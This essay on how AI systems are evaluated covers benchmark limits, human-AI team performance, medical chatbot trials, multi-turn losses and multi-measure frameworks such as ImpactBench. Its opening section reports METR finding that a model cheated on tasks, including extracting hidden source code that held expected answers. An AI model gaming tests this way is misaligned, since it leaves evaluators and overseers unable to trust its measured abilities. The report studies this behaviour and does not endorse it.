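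In June 2026, METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol and detected more cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same harness. METR counts it as cheating when a model exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a forbidden method. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer. METR then calculated the time horizon in three ways:

| How METR treated cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
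|---|---|---|
| As failures, its usual rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | Over 270 hours | Not given |

Leaving out the cheating attempts removed all the data for several of the long tasks, which is why the middle estimate is so uncertain. Counting them as successes gives the model credit for finding the answer. Counting them as failures makes sense for someone who wants to know how often the model will complete tasks without cheating, but it may understate the model's ability, because the model might have been able to solve some of those tasks properly. METR adds that the wording of the instructions can affect how often a model cheats, so the prompt may also have influenced the result.

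METR considered none of the three figures robust. It relied instead on the long-term trend and on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared to conclude that the model was not far ahead of its rivals. OpenAI also had to approve the published account, though METR says the review did not change its conclusions.

Scores can be uncertain even without cheating. Lee (2026) points out in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that Claude Opus 4.6 had solved some of METR's hardest tasks, and that METR's estimate of about 12 hours for the model had a confidence interval from 5 to 66 hours. The tasks also differ from ordinary work. In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin quotes METR's own list of the differences, which includes that a program can score every task and that no task involves other agents.

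### What benchmarks are still good for

Bogdan and de Valois-Franklin (2026), in *Machine Psychometrics*, criticise reliance on benchmarks but accept that progress in AI would be harder to detect, reproduce or communicate without them. Researchers can run the same tasks on every new model for far less than a trial with people costs. Kulveit, Leech and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, want more testing of people and AI together but would keep tests of AI alone as a fast, cheap first screen that answers a different question.

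This defence works best for large differences. Even with the answers blocked, Claude Opus 4.8 scored 73 per cent on SWE-bench Pro, more than three times the best score eight months earlier. Faulty tasks can hardly explain a rise that large, though they could easily explain a gap of two or three points between leading models. Verdent, a company that publishes a guide to SWE-bench Pro, sensibly advises readers to treat the benchmark's rankings as tiers.

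Scores on different benchmarks also tend to rise together, which would be odd if each score reflected only the faults of its benchmark. OpenAI reported that Astra had reached the top of the scale in advanced mathematics, puzzle games and a hacking test, though the puzzle score was the one from the adapter. In METR's study of maintainers, approval rates rose with test scores, perhaps more slowly. Several scores that rise together are therefore better evidence of general improvement than a single rising score.

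But benchmarks can agree because they leave out the same things. Most use tasks with answers that a program can check, and developers can train models on such tasks. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) describes METR's November 2026 update to its tests, which added much longer and more open-ended tasks. Models continued to improve quickly at checkable work, but when METR asked them to design new evaluations, its staff judged none of the designs useful. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) summarises press coverage of the results.

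Keeping test questions secret limits leakage. SWE-bench Pro has 731 public tasks, 858 held-out tasks and 276 private ones, and ARC Prize calculates its main scores from unpublished games. But testing a commercial model usually means sending the questions to its developer's servers. Singh and colleagues note that companies running their own models for the Arena can collect every question sent to those models. Secrecy also makes faults in a test harder to find. OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Pro covered only the public tasks, and outsiders cannot inspect the rest.

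Replacing the questions regularly makes old answers less useful and keeps the test hard enough to separate the best models. ARC Prize expects to replace each version of its benchmark as models master it. However, scores from different versions are not comparable. When METR (2026) changed its tasks and testing software in January, its estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35 and 57 per cent, and its estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55 per cent, although the models had not changed. METR could measure the change because it reran the older models on the new tasks, which is possible only while those models remain available.

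## Why an AI's own score does not predict how people perform with it

Most benchmarks test a model alone, but people usually ask an AI for advice and then decide for themselves. In an invented example, two AI systems each advise a user on 100 cases. The first AI is right in 90 cases. Its user decides correctly in 85 of those 90 and in 2 of the other 10, for a total of 87. The second AI is right in only 85 cases, but it marks the answers that are less certain. Its user decides correctly in 84 of those 85 and in 10 of the other 15, for a total of 94. A buyer who compared the AIs' own scores would choose the first and get seven fewer correct decisions.

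Appropriate reliance means following an AI's advice when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. The first user did neither consistently, abandoning 5 correct recommendations and ending up wrong in 8 of the 10 cases where the AI was wrong. A user who rejects bad advice must still find the right answer.

A user improves on an AI's score only by correcting more of its wrong answers than they spoil of its right ones. The first user corrected 2 and spoiled 5, which lowered the score from the AI's 90 to 87. The second corrected 10 and spoiled 1, which raised it from 85 to 94. A person and an AI achieve complementarity when they do better together than either would alone, so it also depends on how well the person does without help. If both users would have scored 80 alone, AI helped them both, but only the second pair achieved complementarity. If both would have scored 95 alone, neither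 pair achieved it, because both users would have done better without the AI.

### Accuracy where the user needs it

Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2020), in *Is the Most Accurate AI the Best Teammate?*, worked out how a less accurate AI can be the better partner. They imagine a user who either accepts the AI's recommendation or ignores it and does the task from scratch. A right decision earns 1 point, a wrong one costs β points, and doing the task costs λ points of effort. Working alone, the user is right with probability a. The AI states a confidence c, the probability that its recommendation is right. On average:

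accepting earns c − (1 − c)β

doing the task earns a − (1 − a)β − λ

The user should therefore accept whenever c is at least a − λ/(1 + β). If the user never makes a mistake alone, and loses 1 point for a wrong decision and half a point for the effort, the threshold is 0.75.

Suppose a developer improves the AI on some hard cases, so that it is right 70 per cent of the time instead of 50. The AI's own score rises, but the team gains nothing, because the user still does those cases from scratch. A further improvement to 80 per cent would help, because the user could then leave those cases to the AI.

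Bansal and colleagues trained AIs to maximise the team's payoff instead of their own accuracy. On artificial data designed to show the effect, one AI's accuracy fell from 86 to 69 per cent while the team's average payoff rose from 0.59 to 0.65. The researchers also tested the method on four sets of real data, which covered lending, reoffending and deaths in hospital. The training score, which was based on the AI's confidence in the right answer, usually improved. But when the researchers counted right and wrong decisions, the payoff fell in all eight comparisons, so the new training target was also a poor proxy. No people took part, and the imaginary user always calculated correctly and trusted the AI's stated confidence. The results show that the most accurate AI is not necessarily the best teammate, but they don't show how often that happens.

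### People alone, AI alone and both together

People can get very different results from an AI that scores the same on two tasks. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) describes a study in which participants did several tasks with an AI of fixed accuracy. The AI was right 73 per cent of the time both at classifying pictures of birds and at spotting fake hotel reviews. On the birds, people scored 81 per cent alone and 90 per cent with the AI. On the reviews, they scored 55 per cent alone and 69 per cent with the AI, which was 4 points worse than the AI by itself. The reviews would still look like the greater success if people with the AI were compared only with people without it, because the AI raised scores by 14 points on the reviews and 9 on the birds.

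Vaccaro and colleagues pooled 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023, measuring differences in standard deviations so that they could combine different kinds of score. On average, people with AI did better than people alone by 0.64 standard deviations, but worse than the better of the person and the AI by 0.23 (confidence interval 0.07 to 0.39). When people were better than the AI, the combination did better than people alone by 0.46, but when the AI was better, the combination did worse than the AI alone by 0.54.

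The researchers suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust advice about it. In more than 95 per cent of the systems, the person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output. There was a loss of 0.27 on tasks that involved choosing between fixed options, and a gain of 0.19 on tasks that involved creating something, such as a text or an image. The gain came from only 34 results and could be chance.

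The comparison is slightly unfair to teams because the higher of two scores may be higher partly by luck, so the true average loss may be somewhat smaller. The analysis also leaves out tasks that a person or an AI can do only with the other's help.

Most of the AI in those experiments classified or predicted things instead of writing answers, as generative AI does. In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) repeated the analysis for generative AI, with almost no overlap in studies. Across 1,955 comparisons from 420 papers, people with AI beat people alone by 0.53. Only 171 of the comparisons included the AI on its own, and in those, people with AI did worse than the better of the person or the AI alone by 0.35. Most studies, like METR's trials with software developers, can show whether AI helped people but not whether people improved on the AI.

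Combinations of people and AI did better in experiments that gave each a different part of the task. Gains over people alone were also larger in experiments where the AI gave explanations, although the 2024 analysis found no significant effect. These patterns come from comparing different experiments, so other differences between the experiments may explain them. AI agents found the studies and extracted the numbers for the newer analysis, and the researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage.

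Because people working with an AI can do worse than the AI alone, a manager can't assume that a person will catch the AI's mistakes without adding more of their own. But this doesn't settle whether to remove the person. The law may require a human decision, and the experiments measured only the outcomes their designers chose.

### Medical advice from chatbots

The largest gap between an AI's own performance and its users' comes from a randomised trial reported in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026). The researchers asked three doctors to write ten scenarios about everyday health problems and revise them until they agreed on the right level of care for each, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors listed the relevant medical conditions. The researchers then randomly assigned 1,298 people in the UK to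 use one of three chatbots (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+) or, as a control, whatever they would normally use at home. Most of the control group used a search engine or a trusted site such as the NHS website.

Given the full scenarios, the models named a relevant condition in 94.9 per cent of cases and chose the right level of care in 56.3 per cent. People using the same models named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5 per cent of cases and chose the right level of care in fewer than 44.2 per cent. The control group chose the right level of care about as often as the people using the models, and had 1.76 times their odds of naming a relevant condition.

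Information went missing in both directions between users and chatbots. The chatbots mentioned a relevant condition in only 66 to 73 per cent of conversations, partly because users left out symptoms. Of 30 conversations the researchers read closely, 16 began with an incomplete description, and the user mentioned more symptoms later in only seven of those. Users then had trouble choosing among the chatbots' suggestions. The chatbots suggested 2.2 conditions on average, of which 34 per cent were correct. Users' final lists averaged 1.3 conditions, of which 39 per cent were correct, which is little better than picking from the suggestions at random.

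The chatbots also made mistakes. Two users used very similar words to describe the symptoms of a subarachnoid haemorrhage, a dangerous bleed around the brain. One received advice to lie down in a dark room and the other to seek emergency care.

Tests without real users would not have predicted these results. On exam questions about the same conditions, models sometimes scored above 80 per cent where their users had scored below 20. Bean and colleagues then replaced the people with a language model playing the patient. These simulated patients named a relevant condition in 60.7 per cent of conversations, and they did not do best in the same scenarios as real people. That is a problem for other tests that use simulated users. Archiwaranguprok, Kirkland and colleagues (2026), in *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)*, argue that capability is a poor proxy for a model's effects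 on people, but their own scores come from conversations with simulated users. Kulveit and colleagues, who propose testing people and AI together, would use simulated users only for early screening.

The trial ran from August to October 2024, and newer models might produce better questions or clearer advice. The participants were reading about someone else's symptoms, without the worry or physical sensations of being ill. The scoring accepted any list with one relevant condition, which favours longer lists. These limitations don't explain why people with a chatbot did no better than people with a search engine, since both groups worked under the same conditions.

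### When instructions arrive in pieces

Even a patient who eventually mentions every symptom may get worse advice than one who lists them all at the start. In *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025) split the instructions for existing benchmark tasks into several messages. For example, in a maths problem about a boy making snowballs, the first message contained the question, and later messages added, one at a time, how fast he makes them, how many he wants and how fast they melt. They tested 15 models on six kinds of task, including programming and writing.

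The models averaged about 90 per cent when they received the whole instruction at once and about 65 per cent when it arrived in pieces. (The paper reports an average loss of 39 per cent, more than the 28 per cent these figures imply, probably because it averages the losses differently.) The models' best conversations were only slightly worse when the instruction arrived in pieces, but the gap between their best and worst conversations grew much larger. Models tended to guess the missing details, give a full answer too early and then stick to it when new information arrived. In *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?* (2026), deleting a model's own earlier replies partly restored its performance on maths problems, which supports this explanation.

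Laban and colleagues used a language model to play the user, and it kept supplying details until the task was solvable. They think real conversations would go worse. Simulated patients matched real ones poorly in the medical trial, so the size of the loss with real users is uncertain.

Newer models show similar losses. *ThReadMed-QA* (2026) used real patients' questions and follow-ups. GPT-5's score fell from 75.2 out of 100 on the first question to 59.0 by the third, while GPT-4o's fell from 58.2 to 50.2, so GPT-5's lead shrank by about half. Follow-up questions may be harder, which could explain some of the drop. *LLMs Get Lost in Evolving User Intent* (2026) reports losses of up to roughly 30 per cent when users changed what they wanted partway through. In *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?* (2026), the search method that gave the best answers to single questions lost the most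 points when the same questions arrived in pieces.

Conversation can also make an AI useful. *What Human-AI Interaction Leaves Behind* (Herrera-Poyatos, Peláez-González et al., 2026) reanalyses an experiment by Corbett and Tangen on 375 people who strongly believed a popular myth about psychology. One group discussed their own misconception with a chatbot that tried to correct it, another read a textbook refutation, and a third chatted with an AI about something neutral. Immediately afterwards, the corrective chatbot had weakened the false beliefs more than the textbook had. Two months later, the corrective chatbot and textbook groups both still held their misconceptions less strongly than the neutral group. These participants did not have to describe a complicated problem or choose between several diagnoses, which may be why they benefited more easily from the AI's knowledge.

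### Testing people with good and bad advice

A team's average score does not reveal whether a person uses advice selectively. Liu (2026), in *Measuring Human Resilience to Unreliable AI Assistance*, proposes a stress test for this. For each case, the person first makes a judgement alone. The AI then gives advice that the researchers know to be right or wrong, and the person makes a final judgement. For the cases with wrong advice, Liu calculates three numbers:

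B− = the share of first judgements that are right

CP− = the share of final judgements that are right

Δ− = CP− − B−, the change after bad advice

Liu applied these measures to data from five earlier studies. In one, 244 people made 24 judgements about art, and the AI was wrong in five of them. In another with the same design, 223 people with an average of 15.5 years' experience in dermatology judged skin conditions.

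| | Art | Dermatology |
|---|---|---|
| Right before bad advice (B−) | 51.2% | 51.0% |
| Right after bad advice (CP−) | 34.0% | 43.9% |
| Change (Δ−), in percentage points | −17.2 | −7.1 |
| Right first answers kept despite bad advice | 66.6% | 85.1% |
| Wrong first answers corrected after good advice | 30.6% | 10.0% |

The dermatology group lost less from bad advice, but it also gained much less from good advice. Its members may have been better at recognising errors or may have ignored the AI more often. The tasks also differed too much for a direct comparison. In the art study, people who did better when the AI was wrong tended to do worse when it was right (a correlation of −0.42).

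Someone who ignores every recommendation has a Δ− of zero, which looks like perfect resistance to bad advice. If that person is right half the time, they would score 12 out of 24 on the art study's mix of 19 right and 5 wrong recommendations. Someone who followed every recommendation would get the five bad-advice cases wrong but still score 19. A company that judged its software by resistance alone could improve the figure by discouraging people from using the AI. For this reason, Liu recommends also reporting how much people benefit from good advice.

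Blind trust in an AI becomes harmful when its advice gets worse. In a chess study, the AI's advice was good 80 per cent of the time for the first 20 positions and 20 per cent of the time for the last ten. Players' final choices were right 69.6 per cent of the time in the ten positions before the change, but this fell to 20.8 per cent in the next five and recovered only to 32.8 per cent in the last five. Their first judgements, made before they saw the advice, changed little, so the advice caused the fall.

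A study of trip planning also shows why it helps to record people's answers before they receive advice. On average, bad advice lowered accuracy only from 47.3 to 45.7 per cent. Accuracy after bad advice ranged from 21 to 72 per cent across six versions of the task, but people's first answers had varied almost as much, so the range does not show that some versions made people much easier to mislead.

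In the fifth study, on logical reasoning, a tutorial cut the error in self-assessment by about a third among people who had misjudged their own performance, but it did not improve their decisions after bad advice. The tutorial would have looked like a success to anyone who measured only how well people judged themselves.

Liu developed the measures while working with these same data, so they still need testing in new experiments. Five bad-advice cases per person are also too few to score individuals reliably. Asking people to commit to an answer before they see the AI's suggestion may make them think harder than they would at work, where they often see the suggestion first.

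### What people keep after using AI

All of these tests end while the AI is still available. Herrera-Poyatos and colleagues call what a person carries into later work after using AI, including skills, habits and biases, the "residual human state". They define it by comparison with what the same person would have carried away from a different history, such as practising alone or with another kind of AI. Doing worse without a tool is not evidence of lost skill, since an accountant may work slowly without a calculator and still be as good at arithmetic as before.

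Herrera-Poyatos and colleagues discuss a study by Vicente and others of 86 medical students. Some practised a diagnostic task with a simulated AI that was right about most cases but always wrong about one type, and the rest practised alone. Both groups then worked without AI. On the type of case the AI had got wrong, the students who had used it made errors 26 per cent of the time, compared with 1 per cent for the others. On new, ambiguous cases, they also chose the answer that matched the AI's bias more often, 76 per cent of the time compared with 39 per cent. On the remaining cases they made slightly fewer errors than the control group, about 0 against 2 per cent. Herrera-Poyatos and colleagues note that the students may have learned a single wrong cut-off, which would reduce errors on some cases and increase them on others. An average error rate over all cases would mostly depend on how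 many of each type the test contained.

How the AI gives its help may matter too. Cabitza and Vicente compared three kinds of AI support among medical students, who later diagnosed cases without the AI. Some of these cases depended on a sign the students had not been taught. Students who had received feedback after each decision got 55.8 per cent of these cases right, compared with 48.0 per cent for those who had received only the AI's advice and 46.2 per cent for those who had also seen its confidence. But the right answer in all these cases was "positive", so students who had only become more inclined to answer "positive" would also have scored higher. The feedback group did slightly worse than the other two on the remaining cases, and all three groups scored 65 or 66 per cent overall.

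An experiment on mathematics teaching by Bastani and others gives weaker evidence that AI harms learning than its headline result suggests. Some high-school classes practiced with an ordinary chatbot, some with a chatbot designed as a tutor, and a control group without AI. On a scale from 0 to 100, the ordinary chatbot raised practice scores by about 14 points and the tutor raised them by 36. In an exam without AI, students who had used the ordinary chatbot scored about 5 points lower than the control group, while those who had used the tutor scored about the same.

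Herrera-Poyatos and colleagues reproduced these figures but found that the 5-point loss could be due to chance. The 2,848 results came from only 44 classes, and pupils in the same class share a teacher, so their results are not independent. With a correction for the small number of classes, the confidence interval ran from a loss of 12 points to a gain of 1.5. The practice gains remained clear. For the tutor, the same correction rules out an exam gain of more than about 3 points, far less than its 36-point gain in practice. The exam took place minutes after the practice, so it can't show whether any effect lasted. Herrera-Poyatos and colleagues also cite a study by Lira and others, which found that people wrote better on their own after practising with AI.

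For experienced professionals, the worry is that they will lose skills they already have. Herrera-Poyatos and colleagues cite a colonoscopy study by Budzyń and others, which found that doctors working without AI detected fewer adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer, after they had begun to use AI routinely. Because the study was observational rather than randomized, changes in patients or workload could account for some of the fall. The study also doesn't show whether the doctors would recover with practice. Losing unaided skill might matter less in a hospital where the AI is always running, but doctors there still have to notice what the AI misses.

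## Evaluating people and AI together on several dimensions

Doctors who use AI routinely in colonoscopies might find more growths while it is running but fewer when it is off. A hospital that cares about both can't judge the AI by either figure alone, and an average of the two could conceal the loss. The argument for reporting several measures extends this reasoning to other kinds of work:

1. People who bring AI into their work usually have several goals.
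2. Those goals can conflict, so that progress on one comes at the expense of another.
3. How much each goal matters depends on the setting.
4. A single number doesn't show when the goals conflict.

Therefore, an evaluation should report several measures, chosen for the setting in which people will use the AI.

Smart glasses provide a real example of such a conflict. *You Cannot Optimize What You Cannot Measure* (Janaka, Cai and colleagues, 2026) describes GlassMessaging, which let people send messages about 40 per cent faster while doing a physical task. Their accuracy on the physical task was 96.6 per cent, compared with 99.1 per cent otherwise, so they made nearly four times as many errors. The extra errors might be acceptable for someone sorting laundry but not for someone operating machinery.

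Critics object to different parts of the argument. A defender of ordinary benchmarks can deny that goals conflict often enough to matter. ImpactBench, a large set of tests of how AI models treat their users, gives this view some support. It ranked ten models by how often they behaved helpfully and by how often they avoided harmful behaviour, and the two rankings were almost the same (a correlation of 0.94). Someone who runs a public ranking can reply that fixed priorities are worth having, even if they suit some settings badly, because they let everyone compare the same figures. A manager can argue that a single number conceals nothing if its components and their weights are published beside it. Others accept all four premises but think that the extra measures cost too much.

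Kulveit and colleagues also believe that benchmarks comparing AI alone with people alone steer developers towards technology that replaces workers. Economists distinguish such technology, which can lower wages and increase inequality, from technology that makes workers more productive. The claim is plausible, but they offer no direct evidence that different benchmarks would change what companies build. An employer could also use a test of people and AI together to find out how few people it needs. The case for several measures does not depend on their claim about incentives.

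### Proposals for testing people with AI

In an early framework from 2020, Thomas and Uminsky advise organisations to use a range of measures without reducing them to one score, to listen to people's own accounts, and to involve those whom a system will affect most. One of their examples is the law firm Clifford Chance, which replaced billable hours as the basis for bonuses with seven criteria, including quality of work, client service, mentoring and integrity. They argue that it is harder to game several measures at once, although seven measures that all rose with hours worked would give little protection. Clifford Chance's criteria probably are harder to game, partly because someone has to judge a lawyer's integrity, whereas lawyers can record extra hours themselves.

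People's own accounts can reveal problems that nobody thought to measure. Thomas and Uminsky quote the data scientist Chris Wiggins, who points out that designers can't know in advance everything users will experience, and so can't choose measures for all of it.

Haupt and Brynjolfsson (2025), in *AI Should Not Be An Imitation Game*, propose "centaur evaluations", in which people and AI solve tasks together. They argue that these tests would direct development towards helping people and let researchers measure directly whether a system is helpful and easy to interpret. According to Kulveit and colleagues, Haupt and Brynjolfsson's ideas include recruiting online workers, running randomised trials to measure how much a change to the team adds to the result, and holding permanent competitions with leaderboards. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab, where the two are developing the idea, says it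 is still preparing its own centaur evaluations.

Testing people together with AI and reporting several measures are separate reforms, and an evaluator could adopt either one alone. For example, a leaderboard of human-AI teams could still rank them by a single score.

Kulveit and colleagues group their measures into three dimensions. Task performance covers the quality and originality of the result, the time and resources spent, and how stable performance is when conditions change. Outcomes for the person include learning, mental effort, a sense of control and appropriate reliance on the AI. Quality of collaboration covers how much communication the work takes, whether the person and the AI understand the task the same way, and how well they recover from mistakes.

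The most important of these measures depend on how the person and the AI divide the work. When the AI recommends and a person decides, Kulveit and colleagues give priority to whether the person's trust matches the AI's reliability, whether they override the AI at the right times, and whether they stay in control. When the AI decides and a person supervises, the main measures are how many errors the supervisor catches and how long they can keep paying attention. When the AI drafts a document for someone to edit later, the main measures are how much better the final version is and how easy the draft was to revise.

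They also outline a first study, in which programmers would repair real faults in open-source software. Some would work alone and others with an AI, either in real time or by handing work back and forth. The AI would also attempt the faults alone, to show whether the teams improved on it. The researchers would count the faults repaired, check the quality of the code, time the work, and record whether people were right to accept or reject each suggestion. They would also test people's unaided skill before and after. The programmers who worked alone could be the comparison group for that test, since practice also improves scores.

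Kulveit and colleagues divide evaluation into three tiers to limit its cost. Developers would use quick, cheap tests of the AI alone to screen its basic abilities. They would use stand-ins for real teams, such as simulated users, while working out how the person and the AI should interact. They would recruit real participants only for systems close to release, or to find out how well teams perform in a new field.

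### Testing as conditions change

A single session under fixed conditions may not show how an assistant performs when conditions change. Janaka and colleagues therefore propose testing assistants through a planned sequence of changes. They designed the method for smart glasses in which an AI decides when to show information, but it would suit other assistants that adapt to their users. In their example, which uses invented figures, someone walks along a corridor while avoiding obstacles and answering messages, and the corridor becomes crowded halfway through the session.

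The researchers first try simple fixed rules. In the crowd, when the glasses show every message immediately, the walker notices 86 per cent of obstacles and answers 2.9 messages a minute. Holding messages until the walker stops raises the share of obstacles noticed to 96 per cent but cuts answers to 0.9 a minute. The best combinations of the two measures that the rules achieve form a frontier. The researchers then rescale both measures to run from 0 to 1 and calculate how far the adaptive glasses fall from the frontier. The distance is 0.04 in the empty corridor but 0.14 in the crowd, because the glasses take about 40 seconds to detect the change. The average is 0.09.

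That average is itself a single number, and it hides the fault the test was designed to find. Someone who saw only 0.09 could not tell whether the glasses reacted slowly to crowds or were mediocre everywhere, so evaluators should report both distances as well. Janaka and colleagues acknowledge that the choice of scale also affects the result.

Janaka and colleagues also want to see how trust changes over at least three sessions. In the example, the glasses are set to show a message at a bad moment in the second session. Users override the glasses 5 per cent of the time before this mistake, 21 per cent after it and 9 per cent by the end of the third session. If the rate had stayed at 21 per cent, users might have been ignoring glasses that worked well. The extra sessions cost more, and the researchers think an interface that doesn't adapt needs only the usual single test.

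### What ImpactBench found

Archiwaranguprok and colleagues designed ImpactBench to cover effects that tests of ability leave out. Some harms build up over a conversation, as when each reply may seem harmless but the user gradually hands over a decision. The version published in October 2026 has 809 criteria drawn from 26 benchmarks. Outside experts and organisations proposed some of these benchmarks through an open call, and the team adapted others from existing tests on subjects such as child safety and mental health. Each criterion describes an AI behaviour that an observer could recognise. The team classed 460 of these behaviours as desirable and 349 as harmful.

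For each criterion, a simulated user talks to the AI for up to six turns and pushes it towards failure. A second AI then reads the conversation and judges whether the behaviour occurred. Its judgement matched the majority view of outside experts in 83.3 per cent of a small sample.

Across 48,540 conversations, the ten models showed the desirable behaviour 68.7 per cent of the time and avoided the harmful behaviour 53.1 per cent of the time. On these two measures, they did best on privacy and security (80.6 and 72.8 per cent) and worst on learning (45.9 and 16.3 per cent). In one conversation, a simulated student facing a deadline asked for a thesis and an outline. The model first asked for the student's own ideas, but under pressure it wrote the whole essay and called it "ready to paste in". It later refused to invent references, so it would have passed a test that checked only for fabrication.

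The results appear on a public website in the style of a food label, with an overall grade for each model. GPT-5.6 Luna has a B− and Claude Sonnet 5 a C+. Luna also has the better grade for avoiding unsafe advice, but it has an F for promoting learning, while Sonnet has a D−. A school that went by the overall grade would choose the model that is worse at promoting learning, and a school that only checked which model did better at it might not notice that both did badly. Archiwaranguprok and colleagues put the overall grade at the top of the label, even though they argue against judging models by a single score.

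ImpactBench records what an AI does in a conversation, but not how it affects the user afterwards. A test of behaviour is a good substitute for a study of people only if experiments have linked that behaviour to an effect on people, as Cheng and colleagues' did for flattery and willingness to apologise. The percentages also don't show how often failures occur in ordinary use, because the simulated users were trying to cause them. The researchers tested models through developers' programming interfaces, so they did not cover the study modes that some products offer.

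*Psychological Competence as a Missing Dimension in AI Evaluation* (Economides, Sacher and colleagues, 2026) proposes combining several sources of evidence. AI judges would assess a system before release, expert panels would rate its likely psychological effects once people were using it, and users would complete questionnaires over time. The proposal is conceptual and includes no data.

### The same assistant at a triage desk and in a writing class

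Suppose a company sells the same assistant to a hospital and a school. At the hospital, triage nurses decide how urgently each arriving patient needs care, and the assistant makes a suggestion based on their notes. At the school, it comments on pupils' drafts. Economides and colleagues argue that evaluators can rely more on counting errors where there is a clear right answer, but elsewhere need to ask how the conversation affects the user's judgement. By this argument, error counts are more useful for triage, where doctors usually discover the right answer later, than for essays, which have no single correct version.

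The minimum levels in this table are invented, and a real hospital or school would have to set its own.

| | Triage desk | Writing class |
|---|---|---|
| Main measure | Share of very ill patients whom nurses rate as less urgent | Marks for essays that pupils write in class without AI |
| Minimum level | At most 3 percentage points above the share for nurses without AI | No lower than in similar classes without AI |
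| Possible side effect | Other patients rated as very ill: at most 3 points more than before | Gap between weak and strong pupils: no wider than in those classes |
| Reliance | Nurses correct at least 80% of wrong suggestions in practice cases | Pupils can explain at least 80% of the suggestions they accept |
| Speed | The typical assessment takes no longer than before | No limit |
| Period | At least a year, following each patient for a week | A school year, with another essay after the summer holiday |

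The hospital needs a long trial because very ill patients are rare. Suppose 200 people arrive each day, 2 per cent of them are very ill, and nurses without AI underrate how ill 5 per cent of those patients are. If the assistant makes no difference, the hospital needs about 830 very ill patients with it and 830 without it to have an 80 per cent chance of ruling out a rise of 3 percentage points in that error rate. At four such patients a day, that takes nearly 14 months. Ruling out a rise of 1 point would take nine times as many patients and about ten years at one hospital, so several hospitals would have to share the trial.

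The hospital can't rely on its own records to find the patients whom nurses underrated. Thomas and Uminsky describe a study of which entries in medical records best predicted a future stroke. The best predictors included accidental injuries, benign breast lumps and colonoscopies, none of which makes sense as a risk factor. The model was largely identifying people who used a lot of health care, because a stroke appears in the records only if a doctor diagnoses it. Similarly, a patient who gives up waiting and goes to another hospital won't appear among the first hospital's mistakes. Staff would need to check deaths and other hospitals' records, and telephone a sample of patients who left.

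The hospital has to test reliance with practice cases, because nobody should deliberately give nurses wrong advice about real patients. It can follow Janaka and colleagues' method by adding a sudden rush of arrivals halfway through the session, since nurses who check suggestions carefully on a quiet afternoon may check them less carefully when the waiting room is full. The trial should also include a winter, when waits are usually longest.

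Homework marks would be the easiest measure to collect at the school, but the assistant could raise them most by writing the essays itself. Computer marking would make this worse. Thomas and Uminsky report that at least 22 American states used essay-marking software that gave high scores to computer-generated gibberish full of sophisticated words. Teachers should therefore mark essays that pupils write without AI, and should not know which class each essay came from.

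The school also needs to know what kind of help the assistant gives. Ding and Tan (2026) describe a beginner whose program won't play a sound in *Evaluating Multi-turn Human-AI Interaction*. Two AI tutors correctly suspect a mismatch in a variable's name. When the student doesn't understand, one repeats the general principle, while the other tells the student to find the line that creates the name and compare the spellings. Ding and Tan would judge tutors by how clearly they explain their reasoning, how consistent they are, and how well they adjust to what the learner says. They have not tested whether tutors that do well on these criteria teach more, so unaided writing should remain the school's main measure.

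Whether an assistant should answer immediately depends on where it is used. A nurse with a queue needs a suggested level of urgency immediately, but a pupil who asks for a better opening sentence may learn more from being asked what the essay is meant to argue. The school can't assume that the assistant will adjust to the pupils' age. On one ImpactBench criterion, models were 26.7 percentage points less likely to suggest small steps to teenagers than to adults, although this result comes from only 30 conversations for each age group.

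### The case for a single number

However many measures the hospital uses, it has to choose one assistant or none. It must decide how much longer patients can wait in exchange for fewer missed emergencies. By scoring the assistants with published weights, it makes that decision openly and applies it equally to every supplier. Otherwise the person choosing may change the priorities to suit a supplier they already prefer. Adding measures also makes a clear winner less likely. If two assistants each have an even chance of coming out ahead on each of k unrelated measures, the chance that one of them wins on all k is 2 × (1/2)^k, which is 50 per cent for two measures and less than 2 per cent for seven.

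A single number also makes it easier to hold people responsible. Patients and parents can understand a grade, and English ambulance trusts improved sharply once their response times counted towards published star ratings. A manager with ten measures can almost always report some good news. Even if nothing has really changed and each measure is independently as likely to rise as to fall, at least one will rise 99.9 per cent of the time. The manager can also use conflicting goals as excuses, blaming a growing queue on nurses being careful and a missed emergency on their efforts to keep the queue short.

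Setting minimum levels deals with much of this. Before it sees any results, the hospital can commit to rejecting every assistant that fails a minimum, then choosing whichever of the rest leads nurses to underrate the fewest very ill patients. This gives it a ranking in which a good result on one measure can't make up for failure on another. The manager also can't excuse a delay as easily, because the hospital has already said how long a delay it will accept. This works only with a short list of measures, since nobody could hold a manager to all 809 of ImpactBench's criteria. If every assistant fails, the hospital must either buy none or admit that it is lowering its standards.

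A ranking made for one hospital's decision is easier to defend than one published for everyone. The hospital can set priorities for its own patients, but a website that grades assistants for both hospitals and schools has to use priorities that suit one of them badly. The website could instead publish the separate results and let each buyer combine them. Like the star ratings, a single grade can also hide a poor service, which can make it harder to hold people responsible.

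The difficulty of running studies with people is a harder objection to answer. Kulveit and colleagues accept that such studies require ethical approval, recruitment and coordination, and that their results are noisy because people differ in skill and motivation. An AI may also be out of date by the time a study of it is published, as with the trial of medical chatbots that ran in 2024 and came out in 2026. Kulveit and colleagues suggest shared platforms and online recruitment, and cite LMArena's leaderboard as a precedent. But LMArena's votes record only which answer people prefer, and finding out whether pupils write better would take months on any platform.

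Researchers in human–computer interaction already use tested methods to measure trust and mental effort, but these rely on questionnaires or trained observers. Kulveit and colleagues point out that such methods can't scale to a leaderboard with hundreds of remote, often anonymous entries. Records of what users click and type would be easier to collect, but researchers must first show that these records measure trust or effort.

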